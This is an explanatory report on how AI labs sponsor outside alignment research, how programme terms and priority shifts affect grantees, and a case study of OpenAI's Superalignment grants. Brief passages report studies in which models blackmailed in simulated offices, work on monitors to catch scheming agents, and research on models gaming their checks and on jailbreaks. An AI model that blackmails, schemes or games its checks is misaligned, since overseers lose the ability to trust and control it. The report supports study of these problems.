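# What happens to outside alignment research when the AI lab that sponsors it changes its priorities

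## How AI labs sponsor outside alignment research, and what can change

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. The definition in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also includes avoiding harmful side effects and keeping AI under human oversight. A method that keeps a current model aligned may fail on a more capable one, so researchers cannot just improve existing techniques.

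Much alignment research happens inside the labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The labs also support outsiders, including university professors, nonprofit groups and researchers between jobs. These outsiders depend, to widely varying degrees, on a company that may reorganize, lose the manager who liked their project, or decide to spend its money elsewhere.

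OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, a February 2026 statement that accompanied a $7.5 million grant, explains why a lab with its own alignment staff would also fund outside research. It argues that labs are well placed to run experiments that need the newest models and a great deal of computing power, but have no such advantage in theoretical or exploratory work. Independent teams can also pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organization's roadmap". If today's dominant methods turn out not to scale, OpenAI argues, the field will need people who were already working on something different.

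Labs also have more self-interested reasons to sponsor outside research. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of language-technology papers, lists public trust and access to future employees among the things companies gain from working with universities. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past participants in its research fellowship went on to join the company full time. A lab can want both good research and good recruits, but a programme that exists partly for hiring or reputation can also end for reasons unrelated to the quality of the research.

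### The forms of support, and how fast each can stop

An unrestricted gift gives the sponsor the least power to stop the research. Under Harvard's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards*, a donor receives no deliverables and can rarely get the money back unless the university deliberately misused it. University at Buffalo's *Distinguishing Between Gifts and Sponsored Activities* also describes gifts as typically irrevocable. In 2025, Google offered unrestricted gifts of up to $100,000 for about a year of work through *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, a call for proposals that included alignment among its possible topics.

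The sponsor can stop the next gift. Google's *Application Companion* (2026) describes the following year's call, which was for quantum computing, so alignment researchers could not apply again by that route. Google still supported work in the field, though. University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, a notice to prospective applicants, names Google DeepMind and Google.org as backers of a separate 2026 call on the risks of many AI agents interacting, with awards of up to $1 million.

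A grant for a named project can legally be a gift, but it is often what universities call a sponsored award, which gives the sponsor more control. The agreement sets out a research plan, a budget, a period of performance and deliverables, and usually names the key people. Harvard's policy recognizes a funder's power to terminate the agreement or demand repayment if the university has not carried out the plan. The contract determines whether a sponsor may also withdraw because its priorities have changed, and how much notice it must give.

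Labs make some project grants directly. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, for example, offered $10 million. Other grants go through a pooled fund, where several donors contribute and a separate body chooses the projects. In 2026, OpenAI gave $7.5 million to one such fund, the Alignment Project, which UK AISI created. Renaissance Philanthropy, an intermediary, helps administer the grant. UK AISI shortlisted 101 of more than 800 applications, and outside experts and a moderation board reviewed the full proposals before 60 won funding. OpenAI states that its money did not influence the selection and only let the fund support more projects that reviewers had already vetted. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of the £27 million total. If it gave nothing to a later round, the fund would lose roughly a fifth of that sum, a serious loss but far from enough to close it. However, Anthropic,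 Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back the fund, so an industry-wide downturn could reduce several contributions at once.

A fellowship pays a person for a fixed term. The fellowship OpenAI (2026) announced in April runs from September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, and Anthropic's lasts four months. A lab can easily end such a programme by letting the current group finish and not opening applications again. OpenAI could do this without breaking any promise, since it describes its fellowship as a pilot. Current fellows would be protected until their term ended, but four or five months is short for research, and those with unfinished work would soon need another source of money.

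Mentoring usually comes with the stipend but is more fragile, because it can stop the day the mentor resigns or moves to another team. At Anthropic, mentors pitch project ideas and fellows choose among them, so a departing mentor may be the one who thought of the project. A replacement would then have to learn it from the fellow.

Research credits are free use of a company's models, given in place of cash. OpenAI offers researchers up to $1,000 in credits, according to its *Researcher Access Program FAQ*. The credits last 12 months and can't be extended, or transferred if the researcher changes university, but recipients can apply again. On paper, a company can withdraw credits almost at once. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* (2026) allow the company to suspend or terminate a balance where its agreement with the user allows, and to revise the terms by posting a new version. Anthropic's *Supplemental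 Credit Terms* (2024) leave promotional credits to the company's sole discretion. Still, a university department can replace $1,000, so losing the credits alone should seldom end a project.

If a lab withdraws a model, outside researchers can't buy access to it elsewhere, however much money they have. Even paying customers get only limited warning. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialized variants, but it may give as little as two weeks for a preview model. It can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Anthropic acknowledges there that researchers lose models they need for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the old models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained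 model, and hopes to reopen access some day.

Those terms apply to the general public. Permission to use unreleased models or internal information has no such published notice period and depends on whatever the lab and the researcher agreed. It is also scarcer than other forms of help. OpenAI gives its fellows no access to internal systems, and Anthropic's free credits for alignment researchers do not cover nonpublic models.

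A lab can also withdraw a feature while keeping the model available. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service, which lets customers train an existing model further on their own data. OpenAI gave active users eight months' notice, until January 6, 2027, but organizations that had never used the service lost the option on the day of the announcement. Alignment researchers often fine-tune a model to plant a flaw in it and then test whether anyone can find the flaw, so the closure removes one way to run these tests.

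In the best-known example of a sudden stop, OpenAI announced on a Monday in 2023 that it would end support for Codex, a model for writing computer code, by that Thursday. AI as Normal Technology's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. OpenAI's suggested replacement was a different model, so nobody could rerun those experiments exactly. After many complaints, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would keep Codex available to researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead*. Researchers had to apply for access, and could use the model only "for a limited period of time". Current notice periods are a clear improvement on three days, at least for models past the preview stage.

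### Continuity, independence and uptake

Continuity means that a project runs to its planned end and can get funding for the next stage. Completion is easier to observe than later funding. Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and reports that over 65% of them have published work from the fellowship. This is decent evidence that fellows finish their projects, and some of the rest may just need more time. It doesn't show whether they got follow-on funding. That would require knowing who paid for the next year of research and whether the researcher had to change topic to get the money. Hiring complicates the count further, because when a lab recruits a fellow, the research may well continue but the outside project ends.

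Research independence is the freedom to choose questions, reach unwelcome findings and publish them without the sponsor's consent. The agreement with the sponsor is the first place to check for it. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot in which a group at Stanford, a group at Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied summaries of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. The company could review their work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information and information that would help people break its usage rules. Otherwise the partners were free to publish, including findings inconvenient to Anthropic. But Anthropic decided which data they received. It edited or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups of conversations it reviewed, giving brief reasons, and took one question out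 of the Oxford results because it suspected that a badly worded prompt had made the answers misleading. These interventions were small and the reasons plausible, but the right to publish covered only the data that remained after them.

A publication clause is weaker evidence that a lab tolerates unwelcome findings than a published paper that embarrasses it. The strongest evidence would be a lab funding a researcher again after such a paper. Fellows in Anthropic's programme helped to show that models from several labs would resort to blackmail in simulated offices, a finding that reflects badly on the whole industry. If no unwelcome findings appear, there may have been none to find, or the researchers may have chosen safer questions without being asked to.

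Uptake is the use of research results, whether by the sponsor in its models and policies or by anyone else. Good evidence of uptake links a particular result to a particular change it led to. Anthropic gives the example of a fellow whose method for quickly blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) became a key component of its "ASL3" protections, a package of safeguards for deploying more dangerous models. This example is very specific, but Anthropic chose it, and outsiders can't easily tell how many other projects went unread. Citations and downloads are easier to count than changes inside a company, but a paper can be widely cited without changing how any lab trains a model.

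### Kinds of priority shift

A priority shift is a change in what the sponsor puts its resources into, most visibly when it dissolves the team that ran the programme. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) says that OpenAI announced a new fellowship for outsiders within hours of a New Yorker investigation reporting that it had dissolved two safety teams, superalignment and AGI-readiness. A lab's treatment of its internal teams is therefore not a reliable guide to its support for outside work, or vice versa. When a lab dissolves a team, grant money already paid normally stays where it is, but the people who knew why the lab had funded the work, and who would have read the results, may leave. The damage will therefore probably fall mainly on the renewal of grants and the lab's use of the results, and less on work already under way.

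The same thing can happen when a single champion inside the lab leaves. Anthropic ran its conversation-data pilot through one team, which chose partners it already knew and trusted to cope with the problems of a first attempt. That is a sensible way to start, but it makes the arrangement depend on relationships between a few people, and a change in one of their jobs would not make the news.

Commercial and legal pressures can affect outside research even when the lab has no opinion about the research itself. Anthropic retires old models to free capacity for new ones, which disrupts any study that depends on an old model. Legal concerns can lead a lab to give less notice or share less.

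A lab may also shift its priorities towards safety work, which often helps outside researchers. OpenAI joined the Alignment Project after the fund's launch, and more projects received money. But a lab's greater interest in a problem can also displace outside projects, because the lab may hire the outsiders who understand the problem, build its own team to work on the same question, or restrict access to a model it now considers dangerous.

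### Conflicts of interest and the limits of the evidence

Any of these arrangements can create a conflict of interest. Bosten and Kleinberg take their definition from a 2001 book by Michael Davis and Andrew Stark. A person has a conflict of interest when somebody relies on their judgement and they have another interest that tends "to interfere with the proper exercise" of it, making it less reliable than normal. That interest can be money, a loyalty or an emotion. Bosten and Kleinberg apply the definition to researchers with a company affiliation, but it also applies to a professor who evaluates a lab's model while hoping that the lab will renew her grant, even if that hope doesn't change what she writes.

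It is much harder to establish whether ties like hers change alignment research. The labs have run few programmes of this kind, and most are recent. Sponsors announce the winners but seldom publish what became of each project. No experiment has assigned researchers to sponsors at random, and labs pick promising people, who tend to publish, so a high publication rate may reflect the selection more than the money. The Alignment Project could support a better comparison than most, because somebody could follow the roughly 40 shortlisted proposals that missed out alongside the 60 winners. But this would measure the effect of a grant from a pooled fund, so it would not show what happens to people who rely on one lab.

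The existing evidence varies in quality. Contracts and programme documents show what a sponsor may do, which can be very different from what it does. Sponsors' own figures cover results that nobody else can count, but the sponsor chooses what to count. News reports and statements from former staff are often the only record of why a team closed. There are also a few interviews and follow-ups with grantees. Large samples of papers provide many more observations, but they mostly record who employs the authors. Bosten and Kleinberg describe the consequences for research as "yet to be determined" and suggest comparing the same researchers before and after they join a company. Groups that abruptly lost their money or access, sometimes because a philanthropic funder failed, provide the closest thing to an experiment, because the cause had little to do with the quality of their research.

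## What programme documents promise to grantees

A researcher can judge much of the risk of relying on a lab from a programme's published terms. The most informative terms tend to be routine ones, such as when the money arrives or who must approve a paper. Programmes with very similar announcements can differ greatly on these points.

### Programmes run by a single lab

OpenAI's Safety Fellowship lasts just under 21 weeks. OpenAI pays fellows a monthly stipend and provides computing support, credits for its models and a mentor. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley. In return, OpenAI expects "a substantial research output" by the end, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. The announcement leaves the size of the stipend to the application form. It contains no rule on who must approve a publication and no route to a second term.

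Since the term is so short, fellows run little risk of losing their funding partway through. Their difficulty comes when the term ends in February. Someone can build a benchmark in five months, but finding out whether a safety method still works on more capable models will probably take longer. A fellow with a question like that has to start looking for the next grant soon after arriving.

OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. It does not appear to have published their names or topics, or to have changed the terms since the fellowship began in September. Outsiders will therefore have to identify the fellows from their papers, and will miss anyone who never finished one. OpenAI took applications for this group between April 6 and May 3, so if it doesn't invite new ones by the end of spring 2027, the pilot has probably ended.

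Anthropic runs several groups of fellows a year and accepts applications continuously, with an October 18 deadline for the group that starts in January. For the groups that started in May and July 2026, it offered a weekly stipend of $3,850 in the United States or £2,310 in Britain, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, the US stipend totals roughly $67,000 and the computing budget $60,000. A fellow who leaves with unfinished experiments may therefore have to replace a computing budget almost as large as their stipend.

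The experiments should be fairly easy to move. Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and the public versions of commercial ones, so they can continue their work elsewhere if somebody funds it. They have less freedom to choose their subject. Anthropic selects the fellows and matches them with mentors, and each project has to fit the company's research priorities. If Anthropic lost interest in an area, its mentors could stop pitching projects there. The programme would appear to be running as well as before, and researchers in the neglected area would struggle to prove that anything had changed.

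Anthropic aims for every fellow to produce something public, usually a paper. In its terms for the May and July groups, it reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers. In its call for the January group, it reported that over 65% had published work. This may not be a real decline, because producing a paper is different from publishing one, and the later count may include people who have only just finished. Anthropic also says it has supported many fellows in taking safety jobs at other organizations. These jobs are good for the fellows' careers, but a new employer may want them to work on something else.

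Anthropic offers outside alignment researchers free credits at its own discretion, which is a much smaller commitment. The credits don't cover salaries, so they suit projects that could be finished without them.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers a larger sum, up to $50,000, in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several of the suggested topics are in alignment research, including why training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it misbehave much more widely, and how models learn to game the systems that check them. The programme partly makes up for OpenAI's decision to close its own fine-tuning service, although it can't help anyone who needs to fine-tune an OpenAI model. A team that loses its credits can carry on with an open-weight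 model on other computers, if it can afford them.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) commits the company to providing credits within 30 days of receiving an acceptance and the necessary paperwork. Unused credits expire after 12 months. In its guide for applicants, *Safety Research Grants*, the company promises to work with grantees for up to six months, so some may still have credits when that support ends. The company alone selects the grantees. It asked for a one-page summary and planned to review proposals within a week of the September 25 deadline. The terms don't provide for renewal, and they exclude university overheads, the share of a grant that a university takes for buildings and administration. If a university insists on that share, the researcher has to find the money elsewhere or withdraw.

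Thinking Machines Lab may end a grant if the researcher breaks the terms. The terms give it no general right to end one because its plans have changed, which is better protection than Anthropic gives with promotional credits. But this protection is limited, because Tinker comes under separate terms of use and the company can revise the grant terms at any time. The company also caps its liability at $100. Somebody who wrongly lost $40,000 of credits would probably spend more on arbitration than they could recover, and because the arbitration is confidential, other applicants might never hear of the dispute. The company can also transfer the agreement to another company without asking the researcher, who could then have a sponsor they never applied to after a takeover.

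Grantees give up more freedom over publication than over anything else. The company encourages them to publish and claims no ownership of their papers. But before they publish anything that mentions the company, or that uses or builds on its materials, they must send in a copy and wait for written approval. The terms set no deadline for a reply and list no grounds for refusal. Most papers from these grants would probably need approval, since an honest researcher would disclose the source of the funding, and that counts as mentioning the company. By comparison, Anthropic limited its review in the conversation-data pilot to four named concerns.

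A university may be able to negotiate better terms, because a separate agreement would override the standard ones. The programme is also too new for anyone to know how the company will use its veto. It may only want to catch confidential details, but the same clause would let it block an embarrassing result. The company also receives a permanent licence to use the grantee's work for any legal purpose, including training its own models, so it could adopt a good method immediately, though it has no obligation to.

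### How payment dates affect a project

A sponsor that leaves partway through a project does less damage if it has already paid. For example, a hypothetical project costs $600,000 over 24 months, at $25,000 a month, and loses its lab sponsor in month 9. The lab makes no further payments but does not ask for anything back.

| Payment schedule | Received by month 9 | When the money ends |
|---|---|---|
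| The lab pays half at the start and half at month 12 | $300,000 | Month 12 |
| The lab pays everything at the start | $600,000 | Month 24 |
| A second funder pays $300,000 at the start, and the lab pays $150,000 at the start and $150,000 at month 12 | $450,000 | Month 18 |

With the second funder, the team has nine months to replace the lab, compared with three if the lab is the only sponsor and pays in two equal instalments. Three months is very tight, because a decision on a new grant can take most of that time. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists a deadline of September 10, 2025 and decisions between November 5 and 19, eight to ten weeks later. Even that schedule only helps if a suitable call is open when the sponsor leaves.

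Money doesn't help if the experiments need a model that only the lab can provide. Suppose the lab in the example had paid everything at the start and then withdrawn an unreleased model in month 9. The team would have about $375,000 left and no model to run its tests on. It could switch to an open-weight model, but that would change the project if its purpose was to study the lab's model.

### The AI Safety Fund and the closure of its administrator

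A pooled fund ought to protect researchers from some of this, because no single lab decides on each project. The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with over $10 million. According to *AI Safety Fund*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, the money came from the Forum's founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic donors: Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit consultancy that also worked on climate, food and public health, administered the fund.

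In its first round, in 2024, the fund approached researchers instead of holding an open competition. The grants supported new ways of evaluating models, including benchmarks and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The fund paid only for research on already deployed models. This ruled out some interesting work, but grantees therefore did not depend on a lab for access to an unreleased model.

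The AI Safety Fund opened its second round to applications. Its *RFP* (2024), a request for biosecurity proposals, offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year. Applicants had to confirm beforehand that they could sign the fund's standard grant agreement. They also had to plan for outside feedback on their research and for open release of the results, unless release would cause harm. The fund described itself as independent of its donors and promised not to reject applicants for holding critical views of them. That promise is valuable to researchers who worry about offending a lab. The one-year limit is less generous, since a two-year project would need another grant by the halfway point.

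Applications for the biosecurity grants closed on January 20, 2025. On May 12, the Meridian Institute (2025) announced that it was closing (the Forum dates the announcement to June). Meridian described a financial crisis, with less work coming in and poor funding for American nonprofits after recent policy changes. It planned to lay off most of its staff, settle its existing and pending contracts, and finish by the end of September. The fund was losing the organization that ran it in the middle of a grant round, even though nobody at a lab had changed their mind about AI safety.

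The Frontier Model Forum took over the fund and managed it directly. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, named 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who had received more than $5 million in total. Most of the projects concern biological or cyber security. A few are closer to alignment, including one at Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, to build monitors that could catch AI agents scheming, and another at the Institute for Decentralized AI on overseeing networks of many agents.

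The rescue worked for these 11 groups. The Forum published the list almost 11 months after the biosecurity deadline, a long time for a project meant to last a year or less. But some groups may have received their money well before the announcement, and grant decisions are often slow, so it is hard to say how much of the wait Meridian's closure caused.

The change also ended Meridian's role as an independent intermediary between the donors and the researchers, which the Forum had advertised. The manager is now the Forum itself, which the four corporate donors founded. There is no public evidence that the Forum has favoured researchers who flatter its founders, and several of the December projects look for faults in the newest models. But applicants with a proposal that is awkward for the donors now have to place more trust in the Forum.

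The fund also narrowed its plans. In 2024, it announced future open calls on three broad subjects: identifying serious risks from the newest models, assessing strategies for dealing with them, and putting protections in place. An older version of the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page had a form for researchers interested in later rounds. The Forum now intends to spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" aimed at urgent bottlenecks. It hasn't said how much is left. If the total is close to $10 million, less than half can remain, because the second round alone took over $5 million.

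Narrowing may be a sensible use of the last few million dollars, but it discourages theorists and anyone with an exploratory idea, the people OpenAI describes as most in need of support outside the labs.

### The Alignment Project and its missing second round

The Alignment Project is a larger fund and supports longer work. Its 60 or so grants average about £450,000, and applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends that most projects last 6 to 24 months. The grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries and some overheads, so a university can afford to accept one.

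The payment terms are less favourable to grantees. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has spent the money and reported on agreed milestones. If the lab in the invented example had paid this way, the money would have run out in about month 9, unless the contract required notice. A large university can usually cover a gap of a few months, but a small nonprofit may have to stop paying people. In exceptional cases the fund will consider one payment in advance, and a small group would be wise to ask for it.

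A grantee can also lose the money even if the donors' priorities don't change. If the lead researcher moves to another university, the fund terminates the agreement. Academics change jobs often enough to make this a real risk, at least on a two-year grant. If a team can't complete its project, a formal review follows, and the funders may end the grant or ask for part of it back unless the team has a good reason. The sample grant agreement from the UK AI Security Institute also has a clause on "termination for convenience", the usual legal term for ending a contract that nobody has broken. The clause alters a three-month period in the standard conditions, so the notice a grantee receives may depend on the individual grant letter. Applicants have little room to bargain, because the institute says its funding agreements are typically not negotiable.

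Grantees own the intellectual property they create and give the Alignment Project a licence to use it. They must submit a final report, and their deliverables can include papers, code, experiments or prototypes. The UK AI Security Institute decides any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funding source and the type of project, and advises applicants to check before they share results. This may never cause trouble for an ordinary university grant, but a researcher who cares about independence should get any restrictions in writing before signing.

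Each shortlisted team worked on its proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by the institute. After the award, the team and its sponsor typically hold monthly calls, which makes it more likely that somebody at the institute will read the results. As with mentoring at a lab, this contact could end if the expert leaves, but the grant belongs to the institution and should survive the departure.

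Renewal has been the weakest part of the offer. The fund told grantees that extra money might be available but was not guaranteed, and told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for later rounds. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced that the next round would open that summer. A British government press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, gave the same timing. In March, UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* still said that applications would probably reopen in the summer.

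The UK AI Security Institute now says on the website of its fund, *The Alignment Project*, that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason for the change, so outsiders can't tell whether donors withheld money or the government made other plans. Existing awards appear to be unaffected. Those who had been waiting to apply lost out, including the 41 shortlisted teams that narrowly missed a grant the first time.

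### Whether pooling protects grantees

Pooled funding weakens any one lab's control over which projects get money. At the Alignment Project, a panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications. OpenAI joined after reviewers had vetted the proposals, so its statement that it did not influence the selection is credible.

Its lack of influence is partly due to timing, however. Under the UK AI Security Institute's guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Anthropic had been a backer since the launch and could have used this right, but no public record shows that it did. At least one donor has set a condition. Canada's contribution of up to $1 million is specifically for Canadian research, according to CIFAR (2025), a Canadian research institute that supports the fund. This condition is harmless, but a lab could in principle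 ask for its share to go to the topics it likes.

It is also unclear how far the fund pools its donors' money. The funding agreement is between the university and "the funder(s)", and the UK AI Security Institute treats the projects it funds directly as a separate group, for which it recommends only four to six months. Some grantees may therefore have a contract with a single donor. If that donor is a lab, the grantee could be almost as exposed as someone with an ordinary lab grant, even though the fund has 16 backers. Applicants can find out by asking who will sign the agreement and who will pay.

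A pooled fund may gain some distance from the labs, but it depends on its intermediary, as Meridian's collapse shows. The British government is much less likely to run out of money, but ministers can give UK AISI other priorities, and the second round of the Alignment Project disappeared without any lab publicly withdrawing. A researcher with a direct grant from a lab doesn't face the risk that an intermediary will run out of money or change its priorities.

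A pooled fund also depends on donors for new money. The Alignment Project grew from £15 million to £27 million in its first seven months because new donors joined, and OpenAI supplied nearly half of the increase. Two years after the AI Safety Fund launched, the Frontier Model Forum still described it as having "over $10 million", which suggests that its donors had added little. A researcher who moved from one fund to the other would still depend on some of the same donors, since Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences have supported both.

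Pooling is therefore better at protecting an existing grant than at providing the next one. Researchers can add some protection themselves by finding a second funder. The Alignment Project allows grantees to take money from other sources if they declare it, and the AI Safety Fund offered to show strong applications to other philanthropists. As in the invented example, a second funder helps most if it pays early, and its money should not come from the same few companies.

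## OpenAI's Superalignment grants before and after the team was dissolved

OpenAI ran the Superalignment Fast Grants itself rather than through a pooled fund. It named the recipients in April 2024 and dissolved the team behind the programme in May, when almost all of the grant period still lay ahead. The case therefore shows unusually clearly how a lab's change of priorities affects researchers who have just begun to rely on it.

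### The team and its research question

OpenAI set up the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime researcher at the company. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution to the problem and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (quoted in Kahn's 2024 investigation for Fortune, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

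Labs align their models partly by asking people to rank a model's answers, then training the model to produce the kind those people prefer. This works less well once people can't tell which answer is better. When OpenAI announced the grants, it gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code, which nobody could reliably check for danger.

The team had no superhuman model to experiment on, so it used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor. Researchers train a small model on a task, have it label new examples, and train a much larger model on those labels, some of which are wrong. The larger model often does better than its teacher instead of repeating all its mistakes, an effect the team called weak-to-strong generalization. When a model at the level of GPT-2 taught the far more capable GPT-4, GPT-4 performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5,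 better than its teacher but below its full ability, according to *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024).

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), the team said it eventually hoped to use weak-to-strong techniques to align the first model capable of automating alignment research, which could then help with more powerful systems. A small model supervising a larger one is an imperfect stand-in for human supervision, because its mistakes may be quite unlike a person's. But the basic experiment needs only two models of different sizes, so it suited researchers outside the labs.

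### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI opened applications for the grants in December 2023, the same month as the weak-to-strong paper. It offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half of it a stipend and half for computing and other research costs. Project grants lasted one to two years, according to *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants*, a University of Technology Sydney notice for its researchers.

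It is unclear how much of the money came from OpenAI. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* wrote, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic ventures, and that OpenAI handled the publicity and administration. If the comment is right, OpenAI put in at most $5 million, and the programme had a major donor whose priorities did not depend on OpenAI's internal politics.

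TTIC's *Research Highlight*, a profile of one recipient from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, reports 50 awards from 2,700 applicants, a success rate of under 2%. If those 50 shared the full $10 million, the average award was $200,000, so most were probably near the bottom of the advertised range.

OpenAI asked for little in return. It told applicants that it wanted a brief email every quarter and expected grantees to make their results public at the end. These terms were better for research independence than Thinking Machines Lab's, which require written approval before many publications. OpenAI also generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, so that they could decide how to use it. Students could then rent computers from any provider and would not lose access if a manager left OpenAI.

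The less formal benefits depended much more on the team. OpenAI promised to invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its own researchers and planned to hold office hours where grantees could discuss their work. It also hoped to continue the student fellowship beyond the first year "if this goes well".

### The computing pledge and the end of the team

The team was already in trouble when OpenAI opened applications. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman as chief executive, with Sutskever voting in favour. Altman returned within days, after a staff revolt. Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the firing but never went back to work at OpenAI, and Kahn's sources say he played no role in directing the team after Thanksgiving. OpenAI still listed him as a contributor to the grants announcement less than a month later. Applicants that winter had no way of knowing that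 one of the team's two leaders had effectively left.

Sutskever's absence mattered because the team was losing arguments over computing power. Half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20%, and that Sutskever was the only member with enough influence to win these arguments. OpenAI gave the team far less than 20% in its quarterly reviews of the computing budget, and senior managers routinely refused the team's requests for more between reviews.

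OpenAI had never explained how it would calculate the 20%. One source told Kahn that the pledge could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the rest in the last. Under the second schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, because more than three of the four years remained. But this defence is hard to take seriously, because OpenAI then dissolved the team that was supposed to receive the computing power.

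Kahn's account relies on anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment. Five sources said that the shortage grew worse after the fight over Altman, but another said that it had existed from the start. The sources had reason to want anonymity, since OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back departing employees' vested equity if they criticized the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used the provision, that he had not known about it and that the company was fixing its paperwork. A named witness has also described the shortage.

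Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in mid-May 2024, the same week as Ilya Sutskever. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and had found it harder and harder to get its research done. *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a forum post that collected statements as they appeared, quotes his other reasons. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" and thought safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted much more of the company's effort to go into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment.

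Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach. They agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, but wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn describes this approach as putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. This is respectable, because a theory about systems that don't exist yet is difficult to check. But it was awkward for the grantees, because OpenAI had recruited them to study superhuman systems and its leaders were now more interested in the models they were about to release.

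OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* also reports that they joined other research groups. Some of the research continued. That summer, OpenAI published *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper on using AI to help people find mistakes in code, which includes thanks to Leike and Sutskever "for their vision of superalignment". Using AI to help people check other AI systems was one of the subjects the grants supported, so OpenAI still employed people who could have understood the grantees' results.

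### What the grantees produced

Four of the 50 awards can be clearly traced in published papers. The most informative is a joint grant to Zhiyuan Li at TTIC and Sanjeev Arora at Princeton to study weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI's experiments had shown that the effect occurs, but that fine-tuning a strong model on a weak model's labels is not enough on its own. Li and Arora wanted a theory of why the effect occurs, which might lead to better training methods.

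*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu, Li, Arora and colleagues, 2025) gave part of an answer in March 2025, ten months after OpenAI dissolved the team. It studies a much simpler system than GPT-4, in which each model is a network with two layers. The first layer is random and fixed, so only the second layer learns. The teacher has few units and the student has many. Although the student learns only from the teacher's labels, it can end up much more accurate than the teacher.

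If the teacher's error is a small number *E*, the student's error scales roughly as *E* to the power 1.49 in one setting and *E* squared in another. Ignoring constant factors, a teacher with an error of 0.01 could produce a student with an error of about 0.001 in the first setting and 0.0001 in the second. Medvedev and colleagues also proved that the student cannot do better than the square in this kind of system. The improvement is therefore much smaller when the teacher is poor, since squaring an error of 0.5 only reduces it to 0.25.

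For alignment, the limit is probably more useful than the improvement, because it gives researchers a precise reason to doubt that a strong model will always make up for bad supervision. However, these networks are far simpler than language models, so the same exponents may not apply to GPT-4 or its successors. This kind of work also suits people outside a lab, since it requires mathematicians more than expensive computers.

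Medvedev and colleagues published the paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. In an October 2025 version, Li and Arora still credited the OpenAI grant, 18 months after the award. The acknowledgement is strong evidence that they received money, but it doesn't show how much of the grant they received or when. Arora also credited the US National Science Foundation and two military research funders, DARPA and the Office of Naval Research. He could probably have kept working if OpenAI had stopped paying, but a researcher with no other grants might have had to change subject.

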